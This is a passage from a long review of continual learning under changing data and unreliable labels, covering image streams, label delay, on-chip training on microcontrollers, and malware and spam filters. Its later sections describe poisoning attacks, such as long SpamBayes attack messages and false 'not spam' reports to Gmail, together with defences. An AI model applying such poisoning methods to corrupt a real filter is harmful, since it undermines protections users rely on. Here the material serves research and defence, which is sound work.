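By this measure, the ranking reversed. On CGLM, the accuracy of the models trained on the newest photos fell by about 70 percentage points, while the models trained on random stored photos scored about the same as before. In another CGLM test, training on batches of half new photos and half random old ones worked about as well as training on entirely random batches, although the model retained less. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) now lists near-future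 accuracy among the standard measures for online learning.

Online accuracy is still the right measure for some uses. If someone uploads 20 holiday photos, labels the first, and wants a program to label the rest, repeating a recent label is useful, but it doesn't help with a photo that a stranger uploads the next day.

With this shortcut gone, the best method reached a near-future accuracy of 38% on CGLM, with ten updates per batch, and 16% on CLOC, with five. The method was designed for offline continual learning, and it also had a retention of 77% on CGLM. These results show that a method can both retain and adapt well, but they don't show how much updating gains, because they don't include a model that stopped learning.

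Prabhu and colleagues tested a frozen classifier on CGLM and found an updated one 20 to 30 points more accurate. They measured online accuracy, however, so the updated classifier probably gained some of that lead by copying the labels of neighbouring photos. The frozen classifier's decline is better evidence that the photos changed. It lost more than 10 points over the stream, and copying cannot have affected this result because the frozen classifier never saw the new labels. But a frozen model is a weak baseline, and occasional retraining on stored photos might recover much of the lost accuracy.

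### When labels arrive late

In these experiments the correct label is available immediately after each prediction. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the label arrives some number of steps later, where a step is one batch. The model then has to predict today's photos after learning from older ones, but the delay does not create false labels the way late clicks do.

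They added two smaller streams. FMoW contains satellite images from 2002 to 2017, and the model must identify the type of land use. Yearbook contains 33,431 American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013, and the model must predict whether the student is male or female. The table gives online accuracy for a model that is not trained on photos until their labels arrive.

| Stream | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
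|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 20.2% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| CGLM | 24.2% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| FMoW | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Yearbook | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

On CLOC, half of the accuracy lost to delay is lost within the first ten steps. Those steps cover 1,280 photos, or about three hours of the stream, and the appearance of the world's regions can't have changed much in that time. Csaba and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift but mention bursts of photos with the same label as a complementary explanation. The timing suggests that these bursts matter a great deal. On CGLM, neighbouring labels stop being informative after 256 photos, and a ten-step delay covers 640. Accuracy there falls by 7.9 points in the first ten steps and by only 1.5 points after that. On CLOC, where neighbouring labels stay informative for up to 16,384 photos, accuracy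 was still falling at 100 steps, or 12,800 photos.

Yearbook is a clearer case of real change. Ten steps correspond to about three years and 50 steps to about 17. In the 1970s, many more male students had long hair, so long hair became weaker evidence that a student was female. The model without a delay lost some accuracy and soon recovered. With a delay of 17 years, its accuracy fell further and recovered later, because the model was still learning from portraits taken before the change. (At 100 steps, the model also had no labels at all for the first third of the stream, which explains part of its 34-point loss.)

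Extra computation makes up for only part of the loss from delayed labels. Csaba and colleagues varied the number of updates per step from one to eight. On CLOC with a delay of 100 steps, the extra updates made almost no difference. On CGLM they kept helping, but the delayed model still performed worse than one with immediate labels and the same number of updates.

A model can also learn from new photos before their labels arrive. The researchers tried 12 existing methods for this, including training on the model's own guesses, and compared them using equal amounts of computing. Apart from small gains on Yearbook, the methods did no better than waiting for the labels, and often did worse. Several need twice as much computing per update, and a model learned more when the same computing was used to train it on old labelled photos.

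### Training on old photos that resemble the new ones

Csaba and colleagues propose using new photos only to decide which stored photos to train on. For each new photo, the model predicts a label, and the program finds stored photos whose true label matches that prediction. It then selects from these at random, favouring those that look most like the new photo, and trains the model on them instead of on the newest labelled batch. If the new photos seem to show the Eiffel Tower at night, for example, the model trains on labelled night-time photos of the Eiffel Tower. A wrong prediction makes the selected photos less useful, but the model still trains on their stored labels.

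| Stream | Loss recovered at 10 steps | At 50 steps | At 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| CGLM | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| FMoW | 140% | 67% | 45% |
| Yearbook | 1% | 0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the method recovers the accuracy of a model without a delay, but this is true only at the shortest delay, and only on CGLM and FMoW. The poor result on CLOC is more likely due to the variety of its photos than to the size of the buffer. Photos of one landmark, as in CGLM, look alike, while photos from one region of the world, as in CLOC, may have little in common. The buffer held 524,288 photos, which is more than the whole of CGLM but only 1.3% of CLOC. However, varying its size between 10,000 and 80,000 photos on CGLM changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. On Yearbook, the buffer contained few portraits in the new style until their labels arrived.

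The 140% on FMoW means that the delayed model did better than the ordinary model without a delay, so some of the gain must come from something other than undoing the delay. On CGLM, replacing the newest labelled batch with random old photos also raised accuracy considerably. This agrees with the near-future accuracy result that models trained only on the newest photos learn too much from them.

These results also matter to an operator who wants to check labels before training on them. A check that takes ten steps might barely reduce accuracy in a stream like CGLM, given the right choice of old photos, but in a stream like Yearbook during the 1970s it would cause more errors, which no choice of old photos would prevent.

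### Cheap storage and expensive computing

Much research on online learning assumes that a model can store only a small part of its stream. Prabhu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong limit for most commercial systems. Storing all of CLOC cost about $83 at 2017 prices, down from $350 million in 1987, while training a standard replay model on it costs more than $2,000. Letting such models store every photo instead of 40,000 also made little difference to their accuracy. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) found that more elaborate methods could not compete with a simple baseline when the comparison accounted for the computation each method needed.

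The alternative proposed by Prabhu and colleagues keeps an entry for every photo and does almost no training. A fixed pretrained network reduces each photo to 256 numbers, and the program stores these with the photo's label. To classify a new photo, it finds the most similar entries and takes a majority vote of their labels. An approximate search of 40 million entries takes a few milliseconds. Without the search index, the entries for all of CLOC take up about 40 GB at four bytes per number, around 1% of the space needed for the photos.

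In their tests, this method's online accuracy was 35 points higher than that of existing methods on CGLM and 5 points higher on CLOC. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed one update per batch, the method had the best near-future accuracy on CGLM, at 29%, but ordinary replay did better on CLOC. With ten updates per batch, a trained network reached 38% on CGLM. Keeping all the data is therefore most attractive when computing is very limited, and it depends on a pretrained network that suits the task.

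The method also makes labeling mistakes easier to repair. It stores every label, so a wrong one can affect predictions for similar photos for years. But since new labels don't change the network, deleting the wrong entry removes its influence on later predictions.

Privacy is the main objection to keeping all the data. In the European Union, people can often require an organisation to erase their personal data, and the law limits how long it may keep data that identify them. Both rules apply even when storage is cheap. Hammoud and colleagues reply that discarding the data does not guarantee privacy, because training examples can sometimes be reconstructed from a model's parameters. This is a good argument that deletion is not sufficient, but keeping an archive of photos still adds another way for data to leak. The nearest-neighbour method makes erasure requests easier to meet than a trained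 network does, since the operator can delete one person's entries without retraining.

The other objection concerns small devices. Prabhu and colleagues accept that limited storage is realistic for robots and other machines that work offline. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) makes learning without storing any raw data an explicit goal. In *Online Continual Learning under Extreme Memory Constraints* (2020), Fini, Lathuilière and colleagues developed a method for strict memory limits that, they said, most if not all earlier methods exceeded. A microcontroller with 1 MB of memory could hold about 1,000 of the 256-number entries, but would then have no room for the network that produces them.

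The two sides are largely describing different systems. A company with a data centre and permission to keep its data is usually limited more by computing than by storage, and it can also use a stored log for repairs. Other systems can't keep a log because the law or the hardware rules it out, so cheap storage elsewhere doesn't help them.

### Choosing how far back to learn

An operator who keeps the data still has to decide how much of it to use. This involves the same trade-off as choosing the learning rate in the price example. The best amount of history to use changes over time, and nobody knows in advance when the next shift will come.

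Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, developed a method that makes this choice automatically. It is a "black-box" method, meaning it works with any online learner without changing how that learner updates. It runs several copies of the learner, each started at a different time. Some cover the whole stream, others half of it, a quarter and so on, with a second set of overlapping periods between them. For a stream of 1,024 batches, at most 20 copies are active at once. They prove that if the data have been stable since the last change, at least one active copy has trained only on data from after that change, and on at least a quarter of that data.

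The program then estimates each copy's current accuracy, using part of each labelled batch that it sets aside for testing. The latest test examples are the most relevant, but there may be too few for a reliable estimate, so the program keeps doubling the number of recent batches it uses until the estimate changes by more than chance would explain. Suppose a copy was right on 80% of the test examples from the last four batches, 79% from the last eight and 65% from the last sixteen. If only the drop to 65% is too large to be chance, the program uses the eight-batch figure. It then combines the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the more accurate copies, or uses the best single copy if its estimated accuracy is higher than the combination's.

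The researchers tested the method with five learners on satellite images, news headlines and research preprints. The table gives the change in average accuracy compared with running one copy of the same learner. The table also includes Strongly Adaptive Online Learning, a black-box method from 2015.

| Data | Change with the 2025 method (points) | Change with the 2015 method (points) |
|---|---|---|
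| Satellite images | +0.55 to +3.24 | −6.16 to −2.98 |
| News headlines | +0.70 to +1.10 | −0.70 to +0.71 |
| Research preprints | +0.13 to +1.67 | −3.97 to −1.16 |

The new method improved all 15 combinations of learner and dataset, while the older one made 12 of them worse. But most of the gains are small, and they require training many copies of the learner instead of one. If computing is the scarce resource, as Prabhu and colleagues argue, an operator would want to know whether one copy trained with the same total computation could do as well.

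The method must also store its test examples, although Baby and colleagues suggest keeping only those from a fixed recent period. Accuracy can drop briefly after an abrupt shift because the program still relies on estimates from before it. Wrong labels are a more serious problem because the test examples come from the same batches as the training examples. If a fault mislabels several batches in a row, the program will give more weight to copies that have learned the wrong labels, because they will appear more accurate than copies that haven't.

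## Microcontrollers that keep learning after installation

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip, such as those in thermostats, smartwatches and industrial sensors. About 250 billion are in use, according to Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*. Developers normally train a model on a larger computer and copy the finished parameters to the chip, which then only makes predictions. Accuracy often falls after installation because the user has a different voice, an electrode has moved on the skin or a sensor has aged. Sending the new data to a server for retraining requires a connection and may expose private recordings, so some devices train on the chip itself. Training must fit in the chip's fixed memory, and *TinyUDE* (2026) describes on-chip training as far less developed than prediction.

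### What has to fit in RAM

A microcontroller's flash memory keeps its contents when the power is off, and holds the program and other fixed data. RAM holds everything the program changes as it runs. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in such devices and treats peak RAM use as the main limit on what is possible. It adds up the RAM for four parts: a feature extractor that turns the raw input into fewer numbers, a buffer of examples with rules for what to keep and when to train, the model itself, and the learning mechanism that updates it.

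Training needs more RAM than prediction because the program has to keep some layers' inputs for longer. In prediction, it can overwrite each layer's output as soon as later layers have used it. In training, it runs the whole network forwards, calculates the error and then works backwards. The gradient for a weight is the input to that weight times the error at the layer's output, so the program has to keep the inputs, called activations, of every layer whose weights it trains until that error is known. *TrainDeeploy* (2026) reports that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass. Training also generally needs 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, while prediction often works with 8-bit integers.

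For example, the last layer of a small network that sorts pictures into three classes has 6,728 inputs and three outputs, which makes 20,187 parameters. The table gives the memory in kilobytes (thousands of bytes) at four bytes per number. The pictures are 64 × 64 pixels, with three bytes per pixel.

| What the RAM holds | Prediction | Training, batch of 1 | Training, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
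| Buffer of pictures | 12 | 12 | 393 |
| Inputs to the layer (stored activations) | 27 | 27 | 861 |
| Parameters | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Gradients | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | 120 | 201 | 1,416 |

A chip with 256 KB of RAM could train this layer on one picture at a time, but a batch of 32 would not fit even in 1 MB. Adam, a common update method that keeps two running averages for each parameter, would add 161 KB. Training also needs a copy of the parameters in RAM so the program can change them, while prediction can read them from flash.

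The budget covers only one layer, and activations can take up far more memory when the program trains the whole network. In *Self-Learning for Personalized Keyword Spotting on Ultra-Low-Power Audio Sensors*, Rusci, Paci and colleagues (2024) estimated that training a small speech network on batches of 73 recordings needs 0.08 MB for the weights and gradients and 9.6 MB for the activations.

Gradient accumulation reduces the memory that a larger batch needs. The program processes one example at a time, adds its gradients to a running total and updates the parameters only after the last example. For the batch of 32 in the table, this would reduce the stored activations from 861 KB to 27 KB and still produce the same update. If each label arrives with its picture, the device can also discard the picture after processing it, which lowers total memory to 201 KB. Otherwise, it has to keep the pictures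 until the labels arrive.

*BioTrain* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used gradient accumulation to train networks that read brain signals and eye movements. The researchers first had to replace batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values using averages over the whole batch and so needs all the examples at once. Memory use fell from 5.4 MB to 0.67 MB for a batch of eight.

### Ways to save memory

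The simplest method is to train only the last layer or layers. The earlier layers then act as a fixed feature extractor, and the program does not need to store their activations. This design is the most common in the survey by Pavan and colleagues, but it limits how far the model can adapt. In tests on new users, Wang and colleagues found that training the whole network was about 7% more accurate than training the last layer.

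Sparse updates are a compromise in which the program trains selected parts throughout the network. In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured in advance how much each part contributed to accuracy, then searched for the best combination within a memory limit. For one network with 100 KB of extra memory, the search selected the biases of the last 22 layers and some or all of the weights in six layers, and left the first 20 layers unchanged. Biases, the constants a layer adds to its outputs, take little memory to train because their gradients depend only on the error, so the program does not have to store the layer's inputs.

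Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in one byte instead of four, but rounding can then stop the model from learning. Suppose the chip stores a weight of 0.50 as the integer 50, with a scale of 0.01. If the gradient is 1 and the learning rate 0.1, the weight should change by 0.1, or ten stored units. However, the gradient for the stored integer is only 0.01, so the update is 0.001 units, which rounds to zero. Lin and colleagues corrected this by dividing the gradient by the square of the scale. Average accuracy over eight image datasets rose from 64.9% to 73.5%, about the same as with four-byte numbers.

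A device can also store compressed features instead of raw data. Rusci and colleagues kept a summary of the frequencies in each recording, which took 34 times less memory than the audio, so 400 examples fitted in 0.36 MB. However, nobody can listen to the summary to check its label.

Another method avoids storing activations. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in random directions, measures the loss twice and estimates the gradient from the difference. According to *TinyUDE*, these estimates become noisier as the number of parameters grows, which limits the method to very small networks.

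### From 206 KB in 2022 to a complete system in 2026

Lin and colleagues combined sparse updates with one-byte arithmetic, and applied each gradient as soon as it was ready, then discarded it. Training a small image network took 141 KB, compared with 303 MB in PyTorch, a standard training program for larger computers. Most of that reduction came from removing PyTorch's overhead, while sparse updates and the early use of gradients reduced memory by a factor of about 20. On a standard benchmark, training used 206 KB of RAM and reached 89.1% accuracy, above the 88.7% reached by the same model trained on a server.

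This showed that the calculations fit on a microcontroller, but the 206 KB does not leave room for a dataset. Training passed over the labelled pictures ten times, and one uncompressed picture at the resolution used takes 49 KB. Pavan and colleagues criticise many works on efficient training for leaving out the buffer, often the largest part of the total.

Ellis (2026), in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, built a system that also collects its own training data. It runs on a $15 to $40 board with 8 MB of extra RAM and stores the pictures on a memory card. The network distinguishes a blank page, a cup and a pen. It has 20,595 parameters, nearly all of them in the last layer used for the budget above. Training uses about 750 KB of memory and prediction about 235 KB. Training for twenty passes over 90 pictures takes nine minutes and uses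 about 0.07 watt-hours. The trained network classifies 6.3 pictures a second.

In the reported test, accuracy on nine pictures kept out of training was about 67% to 78%. This is a rough figure because each picture counted for 11 percentage points. The system is closer to repeated offline training than to streaming.

### One change, repeated drift and new concepts

Pavan and colleagues classify the works by how the data change after installation. In most of them, the data change only once, when the device is installed. For example, a voice-controlled device might learn its owner's chosen wake word. The device can then stop learning, which protects it from later wrong labels, but any error made during setup remains as long as the device uses that model.

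When drift is repeated, the device has to keep learning and gradually reduce the influence of old data. The survey calls this "concept drift", though it includes changes that affect only the inputs. Only two of the application-oriented works it covers deal with repeated drift, and both correct readings from sensors that drift with temperature or age. One runs in 8 KB of RAM inside the sensor package. Both learn from each reading as it arrives and store no examples, so a wrong reference reading can damage the model at any time.

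Other devices, such as a headset that gradually learns more commands from brain signals, have to learn new concepts without forgetting old ones. Every method of this kind in the survey keeps a buffer of examples, and a wrong label in that buffer can affect many updates.

The survey also finds a gap between benchmarks and real deployments. Papers that propose new methods mostly test them on standard image datasets and assume plenty of correct labels. Papers on real applications deal with speech, body signals and sensor calibration, where labels are scarce, and none of those surveyed uses the new techniques for efficient training. The survey attributes this to the methods' narrow focus on making the update more efficient, when the real obstacle may be the buffer or the labels. Nadalini, Rusci and colleagues (2025) provide a counterexample in *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth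 Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs*. They used sparse updates in a field test and designed the system around its source of labels.

### Labels from users and other sensors

In Ellis's system, the user chooses a class, points the camera and taps a touch sensor, and the program saves the picture in that class's folder. If the user chose the wrong class before taking ten pictures, all ten would be mislabeled. Other devices give the user instructions and label the recordings accordingly. Wang and colleagues assume that users will repeat supervised sessions of this kind from time to time, with reference equipment to provide correct labels. A user who responds late or makes the wrong movement would still produce a wrong label.

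*Help the machine to help you* (2025) describes a program that predicts a user's location from sensor readings and asks the user for a label only when the prediction is uncertain. It then either accepts the answer or challenges it. Challenging answers could catch careless mistakes, but after a real change in the data, the user may be right and the model out of date.

Another sensor can provide labels without the user's help. Nadalini and colleagues trained a network to estimate distances from a single camera image. Their device also has a depth sensor, which uses almost four times as much power as the camera and measures only an 8 × 8 grid of distances. In a new place, the device switches on the depth sensor, collects about 3,000 labelled images and then trains on the chip in 1.2 MB of memory. Collection and training took 17.8 minutes in total, and the typical error fell from 4.9 m to 0.6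 m. The depth readings are noisy, and the model would learn any constant offset in them.

### Labels from the model's own guesses

If no user or second sensor is available, a device can train on its own predictions. Rusci and colleagues tested this with a device that listens for a wake phrase. The user records the phrase three times, a network converts each recording into a list of numbers, and the device averages the three lists to get a reference. It then measures how far new sounds are from this reference, labels close ones as the phrase and distant ones as something else, and ignores those in between. For example, if the user's recordings are at an average distance of 1 and three recordings of other speech are at 3, the device labels sounds below 1.6 as the phrase and those above 2.8 as something else.

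The table gives the results for the largest and smallest networks. Accuracy is the share of wake phrases detected when the device is set to allow one false alarm every two hours.

| Phrase and network size | Wrong labels among guessed wake phrases | Accuracy before training | After training on guesses | After training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey Snips, 482,000 parameters | 1% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
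| Hey Snips, 21,000 parameters | 15% | 62.5% | 81.6% | 99.0% |
| Hey Snapdragon, 482,000 parameters | 48% | 82.6% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Hey Snapdragon, 21,000 parameters | 84% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 100% |

Training improved accuracy by 16 points even when 84% of the guessed wake phrases were wrong. Three things probably helped. Each batch contained six times as many sounds labelled as other sounds as guessed wake phrases, and about 99% of those labels were correct, so only about 13% of the guessed labels in a batch were wrong. Every batch also included the user's three genuine recordings. The loss only requires a guessed wake phrase to be closer to the user's recordings than to other speech, which the researchers consider a fairly soft constraint.

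The last column does not isolate the damage done by wrong labels, because the model trained on correct labels also had far more genuine examples (462 for Hey Snapdragon, compared with about 48 found by the smallest network). Relaxing the limit for accepting a sound gives a better comparison. For Hey Snips, this raised the smallest network's share of wrong labels from 15% to 19% and reduced its accuracy from 81.6% to 74.3%. But for Hey Snapdragon, a medium-sized network became slightly more accurate as its share of wrong labels rose from 64% to 71%, so that share alone does not predict accuracy.

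In another test, the chip labelled sounds played through a loudspeaker in an office. Average accuracy rose again, although it fell for some speakers' voices. In all these experiments, the original model guessed every label and a server then trained the model once. The experiments therefore do not test repeated rounds, in which each updated model guesses the labels for the next round of training.

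Repeating the cycle can reinforce an error. Suppose a model with one coefficient assigns a 60% probability to a wrong answer, and the device keeps training on that answer with a learning rate of 0.1. After about 90 repetitions, the probability has risen to 90% without any new information. Changing the model's answer now takes 31 correct labels, up from eight at the start. Test-then-train evaluation cannot detect the problem because it scores the model against its own guesses, so it counts every answer as correct.

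Rifat, Ashdown and Restuccia (2024), in *DARDA*, describe this accumulation of errors as a weakness of existing methods that adapt continuously without labels. The problem is worse when similar inputs arrive together, as they do in video. Their method estimates what kind of disturbance, such as fog, is affecting the images, and switches to a part of the network trained for similar conditions before adapting further. It was 10.4% more accurate than earlier methods on one image benchmark and needed 77% fewer backward passes. However, the tests used a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Nano, which are much more powerful than microcontrollers.

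There is little direct evidence on how wrong labels affect microcontrollers. Rusci and colleagues counted the wrong labels in their experiment, and Nadalini and colleagues examined noisy depth labels on public datasets. The survey by Pavan and colleagues covers the scarcity of labels much more than their accuracy. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) reports that label noise usually reduces accuracy, but the studies it cites concern machine learning in general or groups of devices that train a shared model. Two of the group studies found that some noise helped. None of this work shows how long a single device would keep an error after months of learning on its own.

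### Noticing and undoing a bad update

Pavan and colleagues point out that nobody can test the final model before installation, because it does not exist yet. A device could test each update on a few stored examples with trusted labels, but a small test is unreliable. With 100 pictures, the score of a model that is right 80% of the time typically varies by about four points through chance, so a ten-point fall would be fairly clear. But at 64 × 64 pixels, those pictures would take 1.2 MB, more than all the flash memory on the board used by Lin and colleagues. They would also be out of date after a real change in the data.

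Keeping an old copy of the model is much easier, because all the parameters of Ellis's network fit in 82 KB, about as much space as seven uncompressed pictures. The system can also keep an earlier version in flash, which it uses if the memory card contains no newer parameters. However, each training run continues from the latest saved parameters, so to remove a mislabelled picture's influence completely, the user has to delete both the picture and the saved parameters before training again.

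A connection would let an operator monitor the device and send it a replacement model. Raghuwanshi and colleagues propose federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and a server combines their updates into a shared model. The examples stay on the devices, so the server's operator cannot check their labels directly. For devices without batteries, they also propose saved checkpoints and a start-up program that can recover from a failed update. These protect against a power cut during installation, but an update trained on wrong labels would install normally.

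## Spam and malware filters retrained on outside reports

Spammers and malware writers keep changing what they send to get past filters, so a filter that stops learning becomes less accurate. A filter that keeps learning needs fresh labels, and attackers can influence these labels by posing as ordinary users when they report messages. They also write part of the training data.

### From a message or file to a new filter

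A spam filter scores each incoming message and sends it to the inbox or the spam folder. The label may come later, when a user reports the message as spam or rescues it from the spam folder. The operator adds the labelled messages to the training data and retrains the filter, for example once a week.

Malware detectors usually get their labels from antivirus companies. A service called VirusTotal runs many companies' scanners on each uploaded file and reports how many flag it. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million samples a day. Researchers commonly label an Android app as malware if at least four scanners flag it and as benign if none do, and discard the rest. A training program then reduces each app to a list of features, such as the permissions it requests, and learns which features go with which label.

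Many of these systems retrain on stored data instead of learning in a single pass, so the operator can correct wrong labels if somebody notices them.

### How quickly malware detectors go out of date

Researchers used to test malware detectors mainly by splitting a collection of apps at random into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a random split puts close relatives of most test apps in the training set, including some that appeared after the test apps. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how much this inflates the results. They used 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malware, training detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

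The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). The detector DREBIN scored 0.91 when the training and test apps were split at random, but 0.58 when they were split by date. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test over a much longer period, with about a million apps. The table gives the results for a detector based on decision trees and trained on apps from 2013 and 2014.

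| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The share of malware missed is better evidence of decay than F1, because F1 also depends on how common malware is in the test data. The collection contains only 23 malware apps from 2025, against 44,640 benign ones. A detector that caught all 23 but flagged 1% of the benign apps would have an F1 below 10%. The decline was uneven, with better scores for 2019 to 2022 than for 2018.

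Richer features help only partly. When Kamol and colleagues added each app's runtime behaviour and code structure, the F1 of the same type of detector rose from 35.7% to 47.9% in the most distant test period, compared with 92.6% on apps from the training period.

Another approach is to replace the trained detector with AI agents that reason about what an app does. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% accuracy on 2017 apps to 62% on 2021 apps, while the agents stayed between about 87% and 92% without such training. The agents in *MARD* (2026) kept an F1 above 84% over five years. These comparisons may favour the agents, because their language models have probably learned from text about malware from those years, which Pendlebury and colleagues' rule against training on later knowledge would forbid. The agents in *Moirae* also missed about 23% of the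 malware from 2021, since some programs misbehave only under conditions that the test did not create.

### What retraining gains

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested monthly retraining. In the versions that needed fewer labels, they labeled only the apps that the detector classified with the least confidence.

| Apps labelled over two years | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
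| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

One cited estimate is that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 709 apps take about nine working days and the full set takes 900 days. For DREBIN, the first nine days bring more than half of the possible gain. However, each of those labels has a large influence on the detector, and apps that confuse a detector may also be hard for people to label.

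Updating a detector's parameters may not be enough if its features stay the same, because new malware can use system functions that did not exist when the developers chose those features. In an experiment with almost 350,000 apps, *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) compared a detector that kept its original features with one that rebuilt them after each detected drift. Rebuilding raised F1 from 65.9% to 75.1%. Rebuilding requires recent apps in their original form, so an operator who has kept only the old feature lists can't do it.

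### Verdicts that change after publication

A malware label can change even if no attacker does anything, because antivirus companies revise their verdicts and VirusTotal adds or removes scanners (*Maat*, 2020). *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) examined ten malicious apps and found that VirusTotal had dropped scanners that correctly flagged two of them, so fewer scanners called those two malicious although the apps had not changed.

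When an app is labeled malware only if at least a fixed number of scanners detect it, losing one scanner can change the label. In the collection used by Haque and colleagues, the minimum was four detections, and about 12% of the malware apps had exactly four. Such an app would no longer qualify as malware if one of those four scanners disappeared.

Haque and colleagues compared the recorded verdicts with newer ones and found that 2,985 of the 369,906 apps labelled as malware (0.8%) now counted as benign. The share was higher for apps from 2017 (5.2%) and 2018 (3.2%). Among the 2017 apps, 48% had lost detections and 36% had gained them. Among apps from 2013, 91% had gained detections, so their labels had become more certain.

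These figures leave out malware that scanners first labeled benign, probably the more serious error for a detector that learns immediately. *Machine Learning (In) Security* cites a study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections. A detector that trains on first-day labels learns to classify some of the newest malware as harmless, much as an advertising model learns to treat a late click as a non-click.

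Waiting avoids some of these errors. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts settle after about a year, and they ended their collection in 2016 partly for this reason. That delay is reasonable for an experiment, but an operator who waited as long would train only on malware at least a year old.

Much shorter delays may also hurt performance. *Machine Learning (In) Security* simulated late labels for a detector that learned from a stream and partly reset itself when it detected drift. A one-day delay halved its precision. With the delay, a version without drift detection did better overall, although it had done worse with immediate labels. The paper's explanation is that by the time the program detects a drift, the pattern it then learns is already out of date. But Android malware can't have changed that much in a day. As in the photograph streams, some of the loss may come from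 similar examples arriving close together.

An operator with a stored log can train on early labels and retrain when they change, instead of waiting for the labels to settle. Until it is retrained, the detector is still exposed to errors in the early labels.

### Correctly labelled spam that damages a filter

Checking labels does not help when harmful messages are correctly labelled. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* using SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on incoming mail and that every message from the attacker was labelled "spam".

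SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

word score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the most informative scores into a score for the whole message. It labels a message as spam if the score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is at or below 0.15, and "unsure" otherwise. An "unsure" label is almost as inconvenient for the user as a wrong one.

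The attacker sends spam that contains many words from ordinary mail. Suppose the training data include 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09, before the adjustment for rare words. If the filter trains on 100 attack messages that contain the word, the score rises to 0.67, and legitimate mail that uses it starts to look like spam.

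In the experiment, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker's share of the data was larger than 1% because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined. The researchers acknowledge that such long messages would probably be easy to notice.

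A narrower attack tried to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. It used 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. The percentage is approximate because there were only 20 targets.

The researchers tried two defences. One trained small filters with and without each new message, tested them on 50 other messages, and excluded the new message from training if it caused too many errors. This caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. However, it could not distinguish the narrow attack from ordinary spam, because the harm appears only when the target message arrives.

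The other defence adjusted the two score thresholds to suit the new data. The filter then stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled nearly all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

Because the SpamBayes model consists of counts, an operator who still has the attack messages can remove their influence exactly by subtracting their words.

### False "not spam" reports against Gmail

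Attackers can also supply wrong labels directly. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, gives a rare account from inside Google of such attempts on a live system. The most advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

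Bursztein does not say how many reports or accounts were involved, or whether any of the attempts made the filter less accurate. Bursztein's description is therefore good evidence that spammers try to corrupt training labels, but not that they succeed. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so false reports that affected one component might not have changed where a message went.

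Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, and checking a new classifier in two ways before it goes into use. Engineers can run it alongside the previous one on the same traffic and compare their outputs. They can also require it to classify a curated set of attacks and normal content correctly. If the outputs differ in the first check, the cause could be poisoning or a genuine change in spam, and the check can't show which. The second check doesn't depend on users' reports, but it can reveal damage only to the kinds of message in the set.

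### Flipped labels in a network of connected devices

Security filters for networks of connected devices, such as cameras and sensors, have to classify traffic as it arrives. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested how five streaming learners, all decision trees or combinations of them, respond when an attacker flips labels in one dataset of such traffic.

They also tested a defence called adversarial training. The program copies each training batch, applies the same kind of attack to the copy and trains on both. The table gives accuracy for different shares of flipped labels.

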